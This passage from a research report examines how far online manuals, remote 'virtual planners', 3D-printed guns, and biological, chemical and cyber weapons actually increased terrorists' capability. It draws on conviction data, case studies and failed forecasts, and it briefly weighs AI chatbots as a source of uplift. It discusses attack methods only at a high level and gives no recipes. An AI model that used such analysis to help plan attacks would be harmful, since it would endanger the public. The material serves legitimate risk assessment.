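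Senator Dianne Feinstein had proposed a ban in 1995, but it took three Congresses to pass. A version became law in 1999, after the massacre at a high school in Littleton, Colorado. The Los Angeles Times' *Bill Takes Aim at Bomb Instructions on Net* quotes her as saying that there had since been "a steady stream of incidents" in which young people used the internet to build bombs. The law makes it a crime to teach or distribute bomb-making information intending that someone use it for a federal crime of violence, or knowing that a particular recipient plans to. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

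The law is narrow because the US Constitution protects the publication of lawfully obtained facts, even when the publisher can foresee that someone will misuse them. The Domestic Policy Council accepted that a narrower law would allow fewer prosecutions. The law could be used to punish someone who knowingly helped a bomber, but not to remove the manuals.

### The "virtual training camp"

After American forces destroyed al-Qaeda's camps in Afghanistan in 2001, the concern shifted to jihadists. In 2006 the communications scholar Gabriel Weimann called the internet an "online terrorism university". Katz (2007), who monitored jihadist websites, told Congress that the United States had to treat the internet as a crucial battleground if it was to defeat the jihadists.

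In *The Internet* (2008), Anne Stenersen, a researcher at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, examined what this university taught. Its best-known collection held about 300 Arabic documents, some 10,000 pages, and the collection's website had recorded more than 390,000 visits by April 2007. Nearly all of the material came from open sources, including American army manuals. Volunteers had compiled much of it, and some of them could not tell good information from bad. One forum member had written almost 800 pages on nuclear weapons after two years of reading about them online.

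There was much less teaching. By January 2007 Stenersen had found only 27 instructional videos by militants or their supporters. Twenty were clearly better than the rest, and 19 of those came from Hezbollah, which is not part of al-Qaeda's movement. Al-Qaeda's official media arm had made none. On one of the largest forums, about 4 percent of discussions were in the training section, compared with 24 percent in the announcements and reports section. The people who answered questions there seemed to have little or no practical experience, and many of those asking appeared to be curious teenagers.

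Stenersen found one organised attempt at distance learning. In 2004 al-Qaeda's Saudi branch published 22 issues of a training magazine and invited readers to email their questions, but no other influential group copied it. She also cites her colleague Petter Nesser's study of how jihadists in Europe trained from the late 1990s on. With one possible exception, he found no cell that had developed its abilities entirely online. Stenersen concluded that the internet was closer to a "pre-school of jihad" than to a university. Even Abu Musab al-Suri, the jihadist strategist who wanted to bring training into every Muslim home, thought beginners should handle explosives only under an experienced supervisor.

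Kenney suggested in 2010 that al-Qaeda had neglected online training because it was of limited value. Fear of surveillance is another possible explanation. Forum members knew that intelligence agencies were watching, so anyone with real experience had a good reason to stay away. Stenersen studied only public websites and could not see what people taught each other by email or in private chats. If fear of surveillance was the main obstacle, a private conversation with an expert might work far better than a forum.

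### What 223 convicted terrorists did online

*Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2017) started with terrorists instead of websites. It covered 223 people whom British courts had convicted of terrorism offences or who had died carrying out an attack in the United Kingdom. The cases ran from 1990 to 2014 and included jihadists and the extreme right, but not Irish republicans. Two researchers read the press reports, court papers and other public sources on each person and recorded whether those sources mentioned particular kinds of online activity.

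| Online activity | Share of the 223 |
|---|---|
| Any activity linked to radicalisation or attack planning | 61% |
| Learned about some aspect of the intended activity | 54% |
| Used online resources to prepare an attack | 32% |
| Communicated with other radicals | 29% |
| Chose violence after seeing something online | 14% |
| Overcame an obstacle in planning an attack | 10% |
| Chose a target after online research | 9% |

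Among offenders in cases since 2012, 76 percent had learned online. Tuerkheimer's prediction that terrorists would avoid the internet was therefore wrong, and Litt's more worried forecast of growing use was more accurate. But the number of offenders each year had not risen much. Gill and Corner had also found, in earlier work on lone attackers, that the internet changed how they learned without increasing their numbers.

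The share who overcame an obstacle, 10 percent, is the closest figure to a measure of uplift. Only half of the convictions concerned a planned attack, so it amounts to about 20 percent of those who could have met such an obstacle. These offenders' attacks did not necessarily succeed. Gill and colleagues give the example of two men who researched car bombs online in 2007, and neither of the bombs they left in London exploded.

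People who plotted against government targets were about 1.6 times as likely to have learned online as people who plotted against civilians. The reported figure, 4.5 times more likely, is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of probabilities when an activity is common. Of those who chose government targets, 83 percent had learned online, so their odds were 0.83 ÷ 0.17, or about 4.9. Dividing by 4.5 gives odds of about 1.1 for the other group, which corresponds to 52 percent, and 83 ÷ 52 is about 1.6.

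People who planned bombings did more online learning than people who planned simpler attacks. Lone actors had 2.64 times the odds of learning online that cell members had, probably because they had no comrades to ask. The study's summary, however, lists cell members among the more frequent learners. People who learned online were also more likely to have met fellow extremists in person, and plotters who had attended training camps were more likely to have learned online. So the internet seems to have supplemented face-to-face contact more often than it replaced it.

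People who carried out a lethal attack were also more likely to have learned online. Online learning may have made attacks deadlier, or the difference may come from press coverage, because Gill and colleagues counted an activity as absent whenever the sources did not mention it. Journalists write far more about killers than about people who sent money to a banned group, so they are more likely to report what a killer read. The study also leaves out plots that police disrupted without a conviction, and most of the Islamic State's online campaign came after the period the study covers.

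### Trained and self-taught attackers

Some self-taught attackers have succeeded. In April 1999 David Copeland, a neo-Nazi who worked alone, set off three nail bombs in London, killing three people and injuring more than a hundred. He had found manuals on the internet, given up on a complicated design and used a simpler one. The instructions clearly helped him, but the internet may have made less difference, since he could have found similar instructions in print.

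In April 2013 the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev killed three people at the Boston Marathon with bombs based on instructions in *Inspire*, an English-language magazine from al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. The attack is the best-known case for the power of online manuals, but prosecutors argued in a 2014 court filing that the brothers would have had difficulty building the bombs without training or help. Investigators never publicly identified a trainer, so the manual may have been enough, perhaps with some practice.

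The two men who left car bombs in London in June 2007 did worse. When the bombs failed, they drove a burning jeep into Glasgow Airport, and the only person who died was one of the attackers. Less than three weeks later, Loo (2007), a security scholar in Singapore, observed that reading a manual does not make anyone a hands-on expert. He asked whether a medical doctor could be expected to master the engineering needed for a car bomb. One of the men was a doctor, but the other was an engineer, whose general technical education had not made up for a lack of practice with this task. The failure is therefore better evidence for Loo's main point than his own example.

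Training doesn't guarantee success either. The leaders of two groups that attacked London's transport system in July 2005 had both trained in Pakistan. The first group killed 52 people. Two weeks later, the second group's bombs failed to explode properly and killed nobody.

Individual cases like these can support almost any conclusion, so it is better to compare many plots. In 2013 the political scientist Thomas Hegghammer published a comparison of jihadist plots in Western countries. Plots that included a veteran of a foreign conflict were about one and a half times as likely to reach the point of attack as plots without one, and about twice as likely to kill someone. War experience involves more than bomb-making lessons, and veterans may be more determined than people who stay at home, but the comparison is still some of the best evidence that practice adds something that reading does not.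 The comparison may even understate the veterans' advantage if intelligence agencies watch returning fighters more closely than other people.

Overall casualty figures are harder to interpret. The magazine Reason describes a study by the political scientist David Benson, who listed al-Qaeda's attacks from 1995 to 2011. The number of people killed or wounded fell steeply after 2001, as internet use was spreading. Benson attributed most of the fall to the group's loss of safe havens in Sudan and Afghanistan, and argued that online instruction could not replace training in person. The timing fits his explanation, but border controls and intelligence work also changed after 2001, and the September 11 attacks were so deadly that almost any later period would look like a decline.

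### *Inspire* and the turn to simpler weapons

*Inspire* first appeared in 2010 and combined propaganda with practical instructions for readers in the West. According to Reed and Ingram (2017), in *Exploring the Role of Instructional Material in AQAP's Inspire and ISIS' Rumiyah*, law enforcement agencies have cited its technical advice in many completed and foiled attacks. The magazine's editor mocked Western officials for fixating on this advice and wrote that a Muslim needed only faith and "the simplest of tools". He had propaganda reasons to say so, but instructions did fill only a handful of each issue's 40 to 50 pages, which Reed and Ingram take as evidence that the editors thought persuasion mattered more.

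The more important change was a shift towards weapons that need hardly any instruction, which anyone watching for better homemade bombs would have missed. The Congressional Research Service's *American Jihadist Terrorism* suggested that homegrown jihadists who lacked the skills for large suicide bombings might turn to simpler methods, such as shootings. In Europe, where guns are harder to get, attackers increasingly used knives and vehicles.

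In July 2016 a man drove a lorry through a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. The Islamic State's magazine *Rumiyah* began publishing that September and gave advice on vehicle attacks in its third issue. Commentators later noticed similarities between its advice and the attacks on a Berlin Christmas market and in Westminster and Stockholm. Reed and Ingram think it would be difficult to establish that the magazine caused these attacks. The attackers could have got the idea from news coverage of Nice, and *Inspire* had suggested using vehicles years before the Nice attack.

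Jihadists killed 273 people in Europe in 2015 and 2016, more than in all earlier years combined, according to Stenersen's *Jihadistenes program i Europa*. A network that included men trained in person in Syria killed 130 people in Paris and 32 in Brussels. The driver in Nice killed 86 with a truck, which takes almost no training to use as a weapon. Together, these attacks account for about nine in ten of the deaths. Very few of the victims died because someone had learned from a website how to make a sophisticated weapon.

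### When someone answers the questions

Islamic State members in Syria developed a more personal form of instruction. They found sympathisers on social media, moved the conversation to a private channel and helped them plan attacks. Gartenstein-Ross calls this the "virtual planner" model and argues that it could do what had once required a physical network, including recruiting people, coordinating targets and timing, and giving technical help with bombs.

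Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal (2016), in *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe*, found that more terrorists were receiving instructions online than before, and that more plots had funding from abroad. In most other respects, they thought the threat was less new than people assumed. The Islamic State used tactics similar to al-Qaeda's, and the two groups' networks overlapped. They expected the Islamic State to attempt large operations if it kept its territory, and small attacks by single actors to become even more frequent if it lost ground.

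The Islamic State lost Mosul and Raqqa in 2017, so only the second half of the forecast can be tested. Single attackers struck in Westminster, Stockholm and elsewhere that year, and Western Europe still had more jihadist plots in 2018 than in any year before 2015. The forecast was right about the direction for at least a year, but it had no end date, and the wave later subsided.

The data for the United States are better. In *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs*, Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens (2017) examined 38 domestic plots and attacks inspired by the Islamic State between March 2014 and March 2017. At least eight, or 21 percent, involved digital contact with one of the group's online operatives. Those eight cases involved 13 plotters, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *From the Editor*. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens preferred the term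 "virtual entrepreneur" because these operatives only sometimes directed an attack. More often they encouraged extreme beliefs, introduced people to other extremists and suggested options.

Contact with an operative did not make these plots especially deadly. The two gunmen in the Garland attack, one of whom had a coach in Syria, wounded a security guard before police killed them. The deadliest attacks in the same period were in San Bernardino, where a couple killed 14 people, and Orlando, where one man killed 49. Investigators found no sign that anyone abroad had directed either attack. Guns are easy to buy in the United States, so a coach has fewer practical problems to solve there.

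The count also includes some very weak plots. In one, a man in Rochester, New York, was in contact with an Islamic State member abroad and planned to attack a restaurant with a machete. His three local accomplices were all FBI informants, who gave him the $40 he needed for the machete and other supplies.

Two cases outside the United States illustrate how much a remote planner could help an attacker and the limits of that help. In July 2016 a Syrian asylum seeker set off a bomb near a music festival in Ansbach, Germany, wounding 15 people and killing only himself. Bavaria's interior minister said the bomber had been chatting online until just before the explosion with someone who influenced the attack. A year later, two brothers in Sydney tried to get a bomb onto an airliner. An Islamic State controller had parts sent to them by air freight from Turkey and guided them online. They gave up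 at the airport, apparently because the bag was too heavy, and police arrested them two weeks later.

The Sydney brothers got much further than most self-taught plotters, and without the controller they would probably not have had a bomb. But he sent them parts as well as advice, so we can't tell from this case what the advice alone would have achieved.

### Information, feedback or motivation

A planner may give a recruit information, correct mistakes or strengthen the recruit's resolve. Planners often do all three in one conversation, which makes the effects hard to separate, but each should affect attacks differently. If correction matters most, recruits with a coach should succeed with difficult weapons where people who only read manuals fail. If encouragement matters most, coaching should instead lead to more attacks, mainly with weapons that anyone can use.

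Information seems to have mattered least. Manuals were plentiful long before the Islamic State's planners appeared, and a coach in 2015 could have added little that a patient recruit could not find. The coach could save a beginner time and pick out the reliable parts from thousands of pages, but this was hardly a new capability.

There is more evidence that remote coaches motivate people. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens found that coaches more commonly encouraged attackers than directed them, and the attacks that spread in Europe were mostly simple. One-way material can also motivate people. Roshonara Choudhry, who stabbed the British politician Stephen Timms in 2010, told police that a video had convinced her that women too had a duty to fight. Still, people who contact a terrorist group are usually already moving towards violence, and Gill and colleagues concluded that many offenders went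 online to reinforce beliefs they already held. Court records may also exaggerate the role of encouragement, because prosecutors have to prove intent and so collect messages about it.

Feedback is the most uncertain of the three. It could supply some of the practical knowledge that Kenney thought manuals conveyed poorly. Levenson's *Ideology Alone is Not Enough* argues that successful attackers have usually combined several ways of learning, and that "cyber coaching" can fill the gaps between them. But no public case clearly shows that remote correction alone turned a failing bomb-maker into a successful one. This is only weak evidence that it can't be done, because few skilled planners seem to have tried, and American air strikes killed several of the best known.

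The closest precedent for chatbots is the remote human coach, whose record is short and mixed. Levenson expects AI to let one coach tutor more people and reply faster. But a chatbot can't mail parts from Turkey, and it can only advise learners on mistakes they notice and describe.

### Printed guns

3D-printed firearms provide a second test, because using a design file takes less skill than following a manual. A 3D printer builds an object in layers from a digital file, so the machine does some of the work that once required a skilled person.

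In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, published the design for a mostly plastic pistol that fired a single shot. People downloaded it about 100,000 times in two days, before the State Department had it removed. Senator Chuck Schumer warned that a felon or a terrorist could now open a gun factory in their garage. Australian police printed two copies to test, and one burst when they fired it. That October, police in Manchester announced they had seized parts for a printed gun. Hobbyists quickly pointed out that the objects looked like spare parts for the printer, and the police admitted they could not be sure the parts were for a gun.

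For several years the warning looked like a false alarm. In October 2019 a far-right attacker tried to enter a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with homemade weapons, some with printed parts. He wanted to prove that such weapons worked. The synagogue's door held, and his guns jammed repeatedly. The jams undermined his demonstration and probably saved lives, but he still killed two people nearby with the guns.

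In 2020 hobbyists released a design for a semi-automatic gun that combined printed and metal parts and was much more reliable than the 2013 pistol. Rebels in Myanmar made copies after the military coup of 2021. In 2022 a court in Sheffield convicted members of a neo-Nazi cell who had a partly built printed gun. In 2023 a Finnish court convicted far-right plotters who had printed semi-automatic weapons. In December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in New York. Police said the man they arrested had a partly printed pistol. Prosecutors charged him with terrorism, but a judge dismissed those charges in September 2025, so the case may not count as terrorism.

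Schumer was right that extremists would print guns, but it took much longer than he implied. How much printing helps them depends on where they live. An American can usually buy a better gun in a shop, so a printed one mainly helps someone who would fail a background check or wants to avoid leaving a record. In Britain or Finland, where legal guns are harder to get, printing may give a plotter a weapon they could otherwise get only through criminals. On the ladder of outcomes, printed guns have clearly reached use and, for some European plotters, probably better performance, though the Sheffield and Finnish groups had not shot anyone by the time courts convicted them.

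The slow improvement of printed guns also helps to explain why jihadist forums taught so little. Gun hobbyists in the United States could legally build and fire their designs, publish the results and correct each other's mistakes, so experienced people had little reason to hide. Jihadists had thousands of pages of instructions but few experienced people willing to discuss them in public. Someone who judged printed guns by the 2013 pistol would have underestimated them, because the number of people testing and correcting the designs was a better guide to later progress than the quality of the first design.

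## Biological, chemical and cyber attacks: forecasts compared with events

Extremists eventually adopted 3D-printed guns, drones, encrypted apps and online manuals, so these four cases are poor tests of whether an early sign predicts adoption. Even if falling prices, official concern and discussion among militants preceded all four, forecasters would still need to know how often those signs appear when no adoption follows. To find out, they would need to study technologies that caused as much alarm but led to few or no attacks. Biological and cyber weapons are good candidates. Chemical weapons are a mixed case, because terrorists have used them repeatedly without killing many people.

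### "More likely than not" by 2013

In December 2008, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, set up by the US Congress, published *World at Risk*. It judged it "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world community acted decisively and urgently. The commission had interviewed more than 250 officials and experts. It studied only biological and nuclear weapons, and thought a biological attack was more likely than a nuclear one.

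The kind of attack most readers would have had in mind did not happen. "More likely than not" means a probability above 50 percent, so the forecast's Brier score is worse than the 0.25 that a 50 percent forecast would have received.

The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) repeated the forecast word for word thirteen months later, including its condition, so its members evidently thought the world still had to act. That makes it harder to defend the forecast by saying that the world did act. Keeping the same odds with less time left also raised the implied annual risk, from about 13 percent (a 50 percent chance over five years) to about 16 percent (the same chance over the remaining four).

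The forecast could also be defended on its wording. The commission listed ricin, a plant poison, among biological weapons, and in 2013 two Americans separately posted letters containing ricin to President Obama and others. Few people would call this terrorism with a weapon of mass destruction, since the letters killed nobody and both senders were trying to frame someone they knew, but the commission had set no minimum level of harm that would exclude it.

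The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, complained within days that the report made no attempt to explain where its odds came from. A base rate would have helped, but it depends heavily on the missing threshold. The 25 years to 2008 contain five five-year periods. A religious cult in Oregon gave 751 people food poisoning in 1984, hoping to keep voters away from a local election. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released biological agents in the early 1990s and harmed nobody. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. Laplace's rule then gives three very different answers:

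| What counts as an attack | Periods with one | Chance in the next five years |
|---|---|---|
| Any release of a biological agent | 3 of 5 | 57% |
| A release that killed someone | 1 of 5 | 29% |
| A biological or nuclear attack that killed 100 people | 0 of 5 | 14% |

The commission's odds look reasonable under the loosest definition but are far too high under the strictest. Starting in 1984, the year of an attack, also inflates the loosest count.

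The commission accepted that no terrorist group could then carry out a biological attack with mass casualties, but argued that a group might gain the ability quickly by recruiting skilled scientists. It worried more about trained biologists turning to terrorism than about existing terrorists learning the science. This concern had some basis, since the Justice Department had that August named Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, as the sender of the anthrax letters. Ivins had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case.

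One of the commissioners, the political scientist Graham Allison, had made similar forecasts before. According to the Cato Institute, he wrote in 1995 that without determined action there was every reason to expect nuclear terrorism against American targets by the end of the decade. In 2004 he called a nuclear terrorist attack on America within ten years more likely than not, and in 2006 he repeated the forecast, again giving ten years. All of these deadlines have passed without an attack. A forecaster can reasonably repeat a warning after its deadline has passed, but should first explain why the earlier forecast was wrong.

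### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, made a more precise forecast. He bet that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting before the end of 2020. In 2017 the psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against him, with the winnings going to charity.

Martin Rees and Steven Pinker set out their opposing arguments in a joint article (Rees 2021, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*). Rees thought that rare but extreme events dominate the risk, and that biotechnology was giving small groups and individuals a power that only states once had. Years of steady improvement could therefore be misleading, much as years of small gains on the stock market can precede a crash. Pinker replied that any specific, extreme kind of event that has never happened is unlikely. He argued that few people want senseless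 destruction, and that only a small fraction of them have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a dangerous virus. He also thought that audiences reward pessimists because they seem more serious than optimists, who come across as naive.

Then Covid-19 killed more than a million people in six months. Rees and Pinker agreed that a laboratory leak would count but a natural pandemic would not. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had come from an animal, but the two men put off settling because they could not rule out a leak from a Wuhan laboratory.

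According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Rees and Pinker agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if two public health agencies from a list of 11 said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. The matching question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved as "no", and Pinker won.

Ridley, who co-wrote a book on the case for a laboratory leak, thinks Rees should have won the bet. Most of the agencies had never taken a position, and one of them was China's. When Ridley asked both men what they believed, Rees thought the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin, and Pinker put the probability at 0.6. Rees lost even though both men thought the event he had bet on had probably happened. In *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) defended the rule because a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline,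 and their original terms had been too vague to settle. He accepted that winning did not resolve the scientific question.

The origin of COVID is still unresolved. Weeks after the bet's deadline, the CIA favored a laboratory origin, but with low confidence, and said that both origins remained plausible (Fortune, 2025). Its judgment would not have counted toward the bet anyway, because it is an intelligence agency. *COVID's origins*, by 23 of the 27 original members of the World Health Organization's advisory group on the subject, reports that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. The forecast is therefore best recorded as unresolved, even though the bet has a winner.

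The dispute hardly matters for forecasting terrorism. Rees's bet covered both accidents and attacks, so if he had won because of an accidental leak, we would have learned a good deal about laboratory safety but almost nothing about terrorists.

### What Aum Shinrikyo could and could not do

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the 1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult should hasten the apocalypse. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the cult's biological weapons programme, the most extensive that any non-state group is known to have run. The cult spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and had its own production buildings. The head of the biological work had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a physician.

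From 1990 to 1993 the cult repeatedly released what it believed to be deadly biological agents in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, nobody fell ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves. The police didn't notice the early attempts. When neighbours later complained of a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult attacked the Tokyo underground in March 1995.

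The cult used sarin, a nerve agent, in that attack. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016). Aum had turned to chemical weapons partly because its biological ones had failed.

Aum Shinrikyo is about as close to a controlled comparison as the history of terrorism offers, because the same leader, with the same money and willingness to kill, succeeded with chemical weapons and failed with biological ones. For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Yuki, Hough and colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult to find out why. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who led the study, attributed the difference to practical skill. He said a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but with biology "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in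 a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The head of the cult's biological work had studied viruses and lacked that feel for bacteria.

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concluded that biological weapons may be far harder for terrorists to make than many people had alleged. Bleek agrees in part, but he thinks the cult's bungling contributed as much to its failure as the difficulty of the task. The cult had a short attention span and tended to skip over technical problems, and a more careful group might do better. Bleek also notes that the failures led Asahara, the cult's leader, to suspect that Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

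### Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State

Al-Qaeda began a serious effort to develop anthrax in 1999. According to the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, the group hired a Pakistani scientist, who left after a dispute about pay, and then a Malaysian with a degree in biology, who fled when American forces invaded Afghanistan in 2001.

A presidential commission on intelligence reported in 2005 that al-Qaeda's biological programme was more advanced than the agencies had believed before the war in Afghanistan. But they had been right that al-Qaeda had only a limited ability to cause mass casualties, according to the passage that OnTheIssues reproduces. The agencies overestimated Iraq's weapons, and the same commission called them "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements on the subject, according to the Arms Control Association. Fear that such weapons would reach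 terrorists had been part of the case for invading Iraq, which makes this one of the most damaging false alarms on record.

Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq added chlorine to about 20 vehicle bombs in 2006 and 2007, then stopped, possibly because the government had restricted the supply. UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use* reports that the group's successor, the Islamic State, assigned hundreds of people to its chemical programme, advertised for scientists abroad and had research teams at the University of Mosul. It made mustard gas and fired it in rockets and mortars. UN investigators had evidence of at least 13 chemical attacks and unconfirmed reports of 35 more. Other published counts range from about 37 to at least 76. The investigators found that the group had looked into acquiring anthrax, but they had no evidence that it used any biological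 agent in an attack.

Establishing who was responsible for a chemical attack can take years. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the treaty body that investigates such attacks, did not attribute a 2015 mustard attack on the Syrian town of Marea to Islamic State until February 2024, according to Rozei (2024), in *Islamic State Group Blamed for Chemical Attack in Syria*. A forecaster who scored a forecast of chemical attacks as soon as it closed could therefore have recorded the wrong result.

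These attacks caused severe injuries but few deaths. The worst known attack, on the Iraqi town of Taza Khurmatu in March 2016, killed two children and injured thousands of people. Four months later, an ordinary truck bomb in Baghdad killed more than 300 people.

### Why such attacks stayed rare

Tacit knowledge explains Aum's record well. It also fits the anthrax letters, if the Justice Department was right that their sender had spent decades working with the disease. But it can't explain why groups that could make chemical weapons used them so little outside war zones.

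Organisation explains more of that. Like its drone programme, the Islamic State's chemical weapons programme needed a university, a payroll and territory, and there is little sign that it passed these skills to followers abroad. The one known exception is the Sydney case described earlier. After the two brothers gave up on bombing an airliner, their controller began teaching them to make a toxic gas device, but police arrested them before they had a working one.

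Many groups may not have wanted these weapons. The CSIS brief says most terrorist organisations have shown limited interest in mass-casualty biological attacks. An infectious disease could also kill the attackers' own supporters. Even the Islamic State seems to have been lukewarm about its chemical weapons. Its propagandists celebrated its drones, but its magazines from the weeks around 16 of its chemical attacks never mentioned those attacks.

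A lack of interest is weak reassurance, though. Groups may ignore a weapon partly because they expect to fail with it, and some might become interested if it became easier to make. A few will persist through years of failure, as Aum did.

Prevention has also played a part, sometimes by accident. In 1990 Japanese police arrested three of Aum's leaders for a fraudulent land purchase. The police knew nothing about the cult's biological work, but the cult feared a raid and dismantled its laboratories, which set the work back by about two years. The invasion of Afghanistan ended al-Qaeda's anthrax work before it was clear whether it would succeed. But prevention can't explain Aum's biological failures, because nobody stopped the cult from releasing what it had made.

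### The "electronic Pearl Harbor"

Warnings of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack that would cripple a country through its computers, go back to the early 1990s. In May 2009 President Obama said that al-Qaeda and other groups had spoken of wanting to launch a cyberattack on the United States, and that terror could now come from "a few key strokes on the computer". He was describing what terrorists wanted and what was possible, without giving a date or a probability, so later events could not have proved him wrong.

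As of mid-2026, nobody had confidently attributed any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. A few cases come close. In April 2015 hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air, apparently on behalf of the Islamic State, but investigators later traced the attack to Russian hackers. Another case that year involved data theft but no destruction. A hacker from Kosovo stole personal details of about 1,300 American military and government staff and gave them to the Islamic State, which published them as a list of targets.

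Whether a cyberattack counts as terrorism also depends on the definition. In 2023 hackers tampered with equipment at a small water company in Pennsylvania, and American officials linked them to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The United States lists the Guards as a terrorist organisation, so the attack might formally count as terrorism. But the Guards are part of Iran's armed forces, and the attack did not interrupt the water supply.

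The obstacles to cyberterrorism must differ from those in biology, because other people have carried out damaging cyber attacks. Hackers whom Ukraine and the United States linked to Russia cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015, and criminals forced the shutdown of a major American fuel pipeline in 2021. Terrorists could in principle have hired or recruited people with similar skills. A more likely explanation for the lack of such attacks by terrorists is that a power cut frightens people less than a massacre does, and that knives, vehicles and guns were easier to use. The internet helped terrorists more with publicity than with cyber attacks. Some researchers warned in 2016 about livestreamed attacks, and in 2019 a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, broadcast part of an attack in which he murdered 51 people.

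### How much reassurance the quiet years offer

No terrorist has killed a hundred people with a biological weapon in the 31 years since the Tokyo attack. If the risk of such an attack had been 9 percent a year, the chance of going 31 years without one would have been only about 5 percent, so estimates that high look wrong. But the chance would have been 73 percent at a risk of 1 percent a year and 97 percent at 0.1 percent, so the record is little help in choosing between those two estimates. If an attack would kill a million people, a risk of 0.1 percent a year means an average of 1,000 deaths a year and a risk of 1 percent means 10,000, although in either case almost every year would pass without an attack.

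The record also describes attackers who did not have AI. The CSIS brief cites assessments that advanced models increasingly outperform highly trained experts at narrow tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Aum badly needed that kind of help, but Bleek thinks that even if the cult had overcome the obstacle that probably defeated it, it would still have faced several others.

How much AI changes the odds therefore depends on how many obstacles it lowers. Suppose an attack requires four steps, and a group has a 20 percent chance of managing each:

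0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16 percent

Suppose an attack requires four independent steps and a group has a 20 percent chance of succeeding at each, which gives it a 0.16 percent chance overall. If AI raises the chance at one step to 80 percent, the overall chance rises to 0.64 percent. If AI instead doubles the chance at every step to 40 percent, the overall chance rises to 2.56 percent, so moderate help throughout would matter more than excellent help with one step. These numbers are invented, and real steps are not independent, because a group careless enough to fail at one is likely to fail at others. Laboratory trials that compare novices with and without AI can measure the gain at some steps, but not whether more groups would attempt an attack.

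## Which early signs told real gains from hype

Officials' warnings about drones and cyberterrorism sounded much alike, but only drones later made any terrorists more dangerous. Forecasters need reliable early signs to tell such warnings apart in time. Several theories of how terrorists adopt technology suggest what to look for, but most explain adoption rather than gains in capability, and several rest mainly on cases in which the terrorists succeeded.

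### Traits of the technology

In *Power to the People*, Audrey Kurth Cronin, an American scholar of terrorism, argues that terrorists take up technologies that are cheap, easy to get, simple to use, and easy to carry and hide. In Broekaert and Clarke's summary of her theory, these technologies are also sold off the shelf and belong to a cluster of new technologies that reinforce each other. Cronin's list also includes effectiveness, maturity, versatility and room for users to modify the technology. Maturity is surprising, because most warnings are about the newest technologies.

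Cronin (2020), in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, explains why these traits tend to occur together. When innovation is "closed", governments pay for the important inventions and restrict access to them, as they did with nuclear weapons and radar. When it is "open", companies sell to anyone and design products that untrained people can use and experiment with. She dates the present open period from 1993, when the US government opened its information technologies to commercial development.

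Cronin's main historical cases are dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of her book, recounts both. Manufacturers copied dynamite so freely that there were as many as 125 varieties, and governments hesitated to restrict it because railways and mines needed it. The Soviet Union kept the Kalashnikov from its allies until 1956, then used it almost as a currency. Rebels defeated state forces 35 percent of the time between 1900 and 1949, and 55 percent after 1950. Cronin cautions that the rifle was not the only reason for the increase. The end of the European empires was obviously another.

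Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers, objects that almost all of these traits also help people do good with a technology. She also wonders why Cronin chose these two weapons and not others, though she calls this a quibble. The choice matters more to a forecaster, because terrorists and rebels adopted both weapons, so the two cases can't show how often they ignored a cheap and simple product.

In 2007 the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman proposed a similar list for judging methods of attack. Its initials spell MURDEROUS: multi-purpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe. Many of the two lists' nineteen items overlap, and together they cover three things: what the technology can do (capability), how easily a terrorist can get and use it (availability), and what it achieves, including the fear it causes (effect). Nobody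 has validated either list against evidence.

Neither Cronin's list of product traits nor Clarke and Newman's can explain why drones brought a real gain in Iraq but not in Europe, since the product was the same in both places. Clarke and Newman's list comes a little closer because it includes whether a method is safe and undetectable, which depends on who is watching.

The lists are also unreliable about timing, because extremists can adopt a technology before it has a mass market. In 1984 Louis Beam, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Texas, set up a computer network for white supremacists when fewer than one in ten Americans owned a computer. CREST compares most terrorist groups to mainstream consumers, who wait until a product is cheap, proven and easy to use, but a forecaster who waited for that point would have missed Beam's network.

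### Traits of the group

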